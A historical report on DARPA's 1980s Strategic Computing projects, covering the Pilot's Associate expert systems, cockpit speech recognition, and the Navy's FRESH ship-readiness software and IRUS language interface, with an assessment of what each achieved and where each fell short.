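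McDonnell rebuilt the software in five months. The engineers gave up on large-scale parallelism, wrote larger rules, let the expert systems run without waiting for one another and replaced some rules with conventional code. In February 1989, the new version ran in real time in a full cockpit, inside a 40-foot dome that displayed the view outside. It had to handle only the first three segments of the mission.

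In this demonstration, the simulated aircraft was flying 200 feet above the ground at 450 knots when an unknown missile site switched on its radar. The tactics planner chose a response based mainly on distance. The aircraft should avoid the site if it was far enough away, or evade it at once if it was close. The mission planner then searched a "danger map", which scored each point on the ground based on known missiles and their fields of view. It first picked a few waypoints, then filled in the route between them. Later, a message redirected the aircraft to a column of tanks, and the associate planned a low route hidden from the missiles by hills.

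Lizza and his colleagues called this a "functional skeleton" rather than a real-time associate. The computers had taken several minutes to prepare the danger map before the flight, and system status did little except monitor the fuel. They claimed only that the gain in speed was impressive.

McDonnell's next version, in October 1990, updated the danger map during the flight and could cope with failed sensors and enemy aircraft. It organized the work of both pilot and associate as a network of tasks, each with conditions that had to remain true. If an attack plan depended on a sensor that failed, the software reported an exception. The part of the network responsible for that task tried to resolve it. If it could not, it passed the exception to a higher level, where the software might replace the whole plan. This version still lacked the depth needed for a robust system. McDonnell had designed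 functions to estimate what the pilot was aware of and to catch the pilot's errors, but had not built them into the demonstration.

By then DARPA had changed the purpose of the project. After the 1988 demonstrations, it told both teams to stop assuming unlimited computing power and to design for the processors of an existing or planned aircraft. McDonnell's team chose the Navy's F/A-18. According to the AGARD paper, DARPA made the change because the demonstration had been a "resounding success", which almost certainly does not mean McDonnell's demonstration. The change made the associate more likely to fly, but the project would no longer create demand for new kinds of computer, which had been one of its original purposes.

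### Speech in the cockpit

DARPA wanted pilots to be able to talk to the associate while their hands were busy, but speech recognition is difficult in a cockpit. The 1983 plan allowed for noise of up to 115 decibels, acceleration of several times the force of gravity, and a helmet and mask that distorted the voice. The pilot's voice would also change under the stress of combat. DARPA estimated that the first cockpit recognizer would need 40 million instructions a second, about the full capacity of the most powerful conventional computers of 1983.

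The plan therefore called for small vocabularies. By 1986, a recognizer trained on a pilot's voice was to identify single words from a list of 100. By 1989, it was to recognize connected speech from any pilot, with a vocabulary of 200 words and strict rules of grammar.

By 1987, Texas Instruments, a DARPA-supported contractor, had a recognizer for 200 words of connected speech, and pilots were testing it in F-16 fighters. The associate needed much less, perhaps fifty short commands. Speech recognition did not hold the associate back, and it was one of the few parts of the project that researchers tried in real aircraft.

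### What still did not work in 1991

The associate had the most trouble understanding the fight. The Good Science Project reports that the software could not reliably recognize certain maneuvers or predict where they would leave the aircraft. This was a serious weakness in an air-to-air system, because the tactics planner had to tell the pilot where the enemy would be in a few seconds. Faster computers would have produced the advice sooner but would not have corrected a misread maneuver.

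Banks and Lizza listed other gaps in 1991. Researchers had no adequate methods for reasoning under uncertainty, even though Lockheed's second demonstration had made some progress with imperfect sensor data. Models of the pilot were also poor. McDonnell's associate had only a rudimentary model of the pilot's workload, and it chose its displays from a general list of what pilots said they needed at each stage of a mission. In the plan, by contrast, an individual pilot would train the associate.

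Verification was also becoming urgent. Engineers could test each rule by itself, but the associate's advice came from thousands of rules acting together in situations the engineers could not list in advance. Edward Gliatti, an Air Force engineer who wrote the official evaluation of the Lisbon symposium, concluded that developers needed better ways to show that such systems worked before they could sell them to users. He noted that pilot-aiding systems existed only in laboratory simulations, and thought the services would have to introduce them gradually to win pilots' confidence.

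The 1983 plan was to have pilots fight on instrumented ranges, where equipment records each aircraft's movements, and to compare their combat performance with and without the associate. Nobody had run this test by May 1991. The teams had demonstrated the associate only in simulators, and the final simulator evaluation, with a pilot in control, was still to come. McDonnell's team was still converting its software from LISP, the usual language of artificial intelligence research, so that it could run on processors like those in an aircraft. The range test probably never took place, since the associate did not reach an operational cockpit. If so, the project produced no direct evidence that an associate made pilots more effective in combat.

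Banks and Lizza defended the project on other grounds. They argued that its purpose was to pull the technology base forward, and so "the program often needed nonexistent technology to implement the design". Building a complete system had exposed gaps that researchers could now work on. Banks and Lizza had run the project and had reason to present it favorably, but the problem of conflicting advice supports their argument. It appeared only when Lockheed combined several expert systems, and it led to the plan and goal graph, a useful method that a laboratory working on one expert system would have had no reason to invent.

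Their defense is less convincing about what technology pull achieved. Almost any missing feature can be counted as a useful discovery of a gap, so the argument could be used to excuse nearly any result. Technology pull also requires researchers to respond, and the managers of the Pilot's Associate had no authority over the managers of the technology base. DARPA did pay Texas Instruments to collect results from eight research programs and fit them into the associate. But five years after the contracts began, the things researchers had not supplied still included reasoning under uncertainty.

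## Battle management for the Navy

Naval officers used part of the battle management application in their daily work, whereas pilots never used the Pilot's Associate in theirs. The part the officers used was a program for tracking and rescheduling ships, although the 1983 plan had promised one that would help an admiral fight a battle.

DARPA designed the system for a carrier battle group, an aircraft carrier and its escorts. Existing military computers gave commanders data, but none helped them think of options or weigh conflicting goals. The new software was to support the whole decision cycle, from inferring the enemy's intentions to monitoring the plan the commander chose. It would run each possible course of action through a very fast rule-based simulation, then compare how well each protected the commander's ships, how much it damaged the enemy and whether it obeyed the rules of engagement.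 If events later diverged from the simulation, the commander would need a new plan and the cycle would begin again.

DARPA estimated that a demonstration version of the battle management system, concentrating on air forces and strikes, would need 20,000 rules, ten times as many as an average expert system had in 1983. Its computers would have to execute 10 billion instructions a second, which was also DARPA's lowest estimate for the land vehicle's vision software. Understanding the commander's English would by itself require about 1 billion.

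### One application becomes three

The plan described a single system, but the work soon split into separate projects, as Alex Roland and Philip Shiman (2002) recount in their history of the program, *Strategic Computing*. Carnegie Mellon University proposed a shipboard system building on its earlier program, ZOG. This became the Combat Action Team, software meant to warn of threats to a carrier group and recommend responses. DARPA persuaded the Navy to support the idea, and the Naval Ocean Systems Center, a Navy laboratory in San Diego, became the university's partner. A separate project served the Pacific Fleet's headquarters at Pearl Harbor, and DARPA later added an Army version for land combat.

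The Pearl Harbor project was to have five expert systems. The Force Requirements Expert System (FRESH) would monitor the readiness of the fleet's ships and help assign them. Another program would compare American and hostile forces, and a third would simulate campaigns. The last two would draft operation plans and help develop strategy for the whole theater. Together they covered much of the promised cycle, across an ocean rather than in a single battle, but none was specifically assigned to work out what an enemy intended.

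Contractors installed the computers in 1985. FRESH arrived in June 1986, and its developers demonstrated it to DARPA and the Navy that August. Work on a second program, which compared forces, began in August 1987, nearly a year behind schedule, and work on the other three did not start until 1988.

### A test bed next to the headquarters

In March 1986, the project completed a test bed for FRESH in a room near the fleet's operational headquarters. The test bed received the same data as the headquarters, but the developers isolated its computers so that a mistake could not affect real operations. Experienced officers and technicians tried the software on current problems and told the developers what was wrong with it.

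The Navy also set the requirements, so DARPA did not have to guess what a fleet staff needed. Texas Instruments and a smaller contractor, BTG, built FRESH by asking officers how they made scheduling decisions and turning the answers into rules. They began with a small set of problems, gave the staff a working program early and issued new software every 45 to 90 days.

This arrangement avoided two of the land vehicle's difficulties, because the users worked next door and the developers could test a change on real data without staging a public demonstration. The test bed was less successful at moving new computers from the research program into use. DARPA had hoped to install its experimental parallel machines at Pearl Harbor, but after the budget cuts of 1986 the battle management projects did not get the machines they expected.

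### From a broken radar to a replacement ship

The fullest description of FRESH in use comes from Sherwood (1988), a naval supply officer who visited Pearl Harbor. *System Input/Output Changes Required to Export the Force Requirements Expert System (FRESH)* reproduces scenarios that the Naval Ocean Systems Center wrote to show which questions the program could answer. In one, the cruiser USS Worden is about to leave Pearl Harbor in March 1987 to cross the Sea of Japan. The mission requires a sonar, a surface search radar and a three-dimensional air search radar, and the air search radar fails.

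The ship reports the fault and rates its effect. On the Navy's scale, C3 meant marginally ready for combat and C4 meant not ready. Worden reports a C3 fault and a similar loss of ability in anti-aircraft warfare. In early 1988 an operator still had to type such reports into FRESH, although the Navy planned an automatic link for that summer. The software compared each rating with a threshold the staff had set for the ship's main mission and issued an alert if the ship fell short.

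The alert showed that a ship had a problem but not the cause, so the staff had to query the database. In the scenario, they asked how long the repair would take and which other cruisers in port had the same radar. They then asked about one candidate, USS Halsey: whether its radar worked, what it was scheduled to do and how much fuel it had left.

FRESH could also rank replacements. If the mission called for strong air defenses, an officer would set a high threshold for anti-aircraft warfare, and the software would exclude ships below it and rank the rest by their ability to do the job. It also accounted for a Navy policy that limited deployments to six months and required twelve months of operating from the home port between them. The staff could ask why one ship ranked above another, which operations a ship would miss if they diverted it, and how much time and fuel the trip would take. The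 Worden scenario ends with the staff's questions, without a recommendation, and in practice an officer would have made the choice.

The ranking depended on a database with serious errors. The developers had used equipment data from the first ship of each class and assumed that its sister ships were identical. The Navy's parts center believed that, five years after construction of a class began, later ships shared at most half of their equipment with the first. FRESH could therefore recommend a ship because of equipment it did not carry. A faster computer or better rules would not have prevented this. The errors also slowed development, because programmers had to find out whether each wrong answer came from the software or the data.

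### How much time FRESH saved

According to Roland and Shiman, by 1987 FRESH took 90 minutes to do tasks that usually took the fleet staff 15 hours. They do not name the tasks or say who timed them. The Good Science Project repeats the figure for "certain planning tasks" without giving more detail.

Sherwood provides separate evidence that the saving was large. He watched the staff at Pearl Harbor take minutes to make updates and decisions about damaged ships, work that had previously taken several hours. The Atlantic Fleet, which had no such program, could need several people and a full working day to find a replacement for one ship. A tenfold saving is therefore plausible for work that consisted mainly of looking up and comparing ships. But Sherwood did not set out to test how effective FRESH was, and he did not compare the quality of the decisions.

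Accounts also give different impressions of how much the Navy used the program. Roland and Shiman report that by 1987 the staff routinely used it to monitor ships' readiness. Sherwood wrote in March 1988 that its real-time operational uses were "very limited", and that it mainly produced a list of alerts for the daily staff meeting. These accounts are compatible, since producing a daily list is a routine but narrow use.

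FRESH was weakest at making schedules from scratch. It was supposed to produce five-year schedules from which the staff would derive quarterly ones. Instead the staff drew up the quarterly schedules by hand, which could take weeks or months, and fed them into FRESH. The software then scheduled a whole battle group around the carrier's maintenance, although destroyers need maintenance at different times from carriers.

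The system was much better at hypothetical questions. An officer could suppose that a cruiser could not sail, or that one ship had replaced another, and examine the consequences without changing the real data. At Atlantic Fleet headquarters, such questions took so much work that the staff rarely attempted them and tended to wait until a ship had failed.

### Typed questions, not speech

Fleet commanders relied on two operators, on duty around the clock, to query the computers at Pearl Harbor for them. DARPA wanted to make the operators unnecessary with a natural language interface, software that lets a user question a computer in ordinary English. The research company BBN supplied one called IRUS, and Texas Instruments built it into FRESH.

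IRUS handled typed questions. *Out of the Laboratory*, a 1986 account from BBN by Weischedel, Walker and colleagues, discusses what a Navy user "types" and how the program copes with typing errors. Weischedel's *Research and Development in Natural Language Understanding*, also from BBN, treats speech as a separate project that borrowed a grammar and other components from this work. The Good Science Project confuses the two technologies when it credits IRUS with a "speech recognition vocabulary" of almost 5,000 words. Under the 1983 plan, the commander was supposed to be able to talk to the machine, but a speech program must first work out which words the user said, and IRUS received them from a keyboard.

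Typed English was still difficult to interpret. To answer a question such as how many times the carrier Eisenhower had dropped to C3 in the past year, IRUS analyzed the sentence's grammar, then used a dictionary and rules about naval terms to turn it into a formula in logic. Other software translated the formula into a query for the fleet's database, which had about 40 tables and 250 fields. The dictionary had to cover expressions such as "blue forces", which means American forces.

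BBN had developed IRUS in the laboratory for up to seven years, but nobody had tested it thoroughly outside research. The Navy's questions exposed a weakness in how IRUS represented meaning. To count the times a ship had been at C3, the program needed to treat each occurrence as a separate item with its own date, which the original version could not do. BBN replaced that part of the software. The grammar needed few changes, mostly for military forms of dates and times. The project is a good example of technology pull, and it worked partly because the technology was already fairly mature when work on the application began.

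By the August 1986 demonstration, IRUS recognized about 5,000 words, including proper names. It still could not handle some kinds of sentences, such as those that joined several clauses or left words out, and it had only a limited ability to follow a conversation from one question to the next. A separate program from the University of Southern California composed answers in English. BBN combined it with IRUS and demonstrated the two together in May 1987.

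### Trials aboard the Carl Vinson

The shipboard system had a harder job because it dealt with threats to a carrier group. The Navy installed it on the carrier USS Carl Vinson in early 1986, and officers became convinced it was useful during fleet exercises that May. In August the ship received an improved version and took it on a six-month tour of the western Pacific.

The software could not run in real time. At Pearl Harbor a delay of an hour or so was tolerable, since a replacement ship might need days to reach its station. But a carrier under attack might have only minutes, so late advice would be useless. Roland and Shiman nevertheless report that the system showed real promise.

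Carnegie Mellon's researchers had to develop the software without seeing the data it would use. Much of the data was secret, and the researchers neither had security clearances nor wanted them. They guessed what the Navy's data would look like and tested the software on invented examples. Twice a year they sent a new version to the Naval Ocean Systems Center, whose staff adjusted it and added real data. The Navy removed everything classified before returning the software.

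The Good Science Project considers this a small drawback given the university's expertise. Navy staff did make long visits to Pittsburgh, and the two sides worked well together. But an expert system depends on detailed knowledge of its subject, and if a recommendation went wrong at sea, the researchers could not examine the facts that had produced it. The arrangement at Pearl Harbor was much better because the developers there had live data and worked near the officers who understood it.

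### How much of the cycle the Navy received

The Good Science Project judges that the naval projects clearly achieved their short-term goals. That judgment is fair if the goal was to help a busy staff with slow, repetitive work, but FRESH delivered much less than the cycle in the 1983 plan.

| Step in the 1983 plan | FRESH in early 1988 |
|---|---|
| Infer what the enemy intends | Stored reported positions of hostile forces, but not an assessment of their intentions |
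| Generate courses of action | Proposed replacement ships |
| Simulate the outcomes | Calculated effects on schedules, travel time and fuel, but not the result of a battle |
| Explain the ranking | Explained why one replacement ranked above another |
| Write and distribute the operation plan | Updated ships' schedules, which people then distributed |
| Monitor events and replan | Issued alerts when a ship's readiness fell |
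| Modify its own rules after each phase of a battle | Relied on contractors for new software |

Most of the missing steps required a model of an opponent. The Navy's database listed each ship's fuel, equipment and schedule, though often incorrectly. No database contains an enemy's intentions, which the enemy may try to disguise.

FRESH had no authority to move a ship. It could issue an alert without a query, but the staff set the thresholds, and officers selected the replacement ship and changed the orders. The Atlantic Fleet's staff wanted a version that would automatically send a revised schedule to the ships once the staff had approved it, but FRESH could not do this in 1988. Its influence was indirect. If the database wrongly described a ship as unsuitable, that ship might never appear on the list from which an officer chose.
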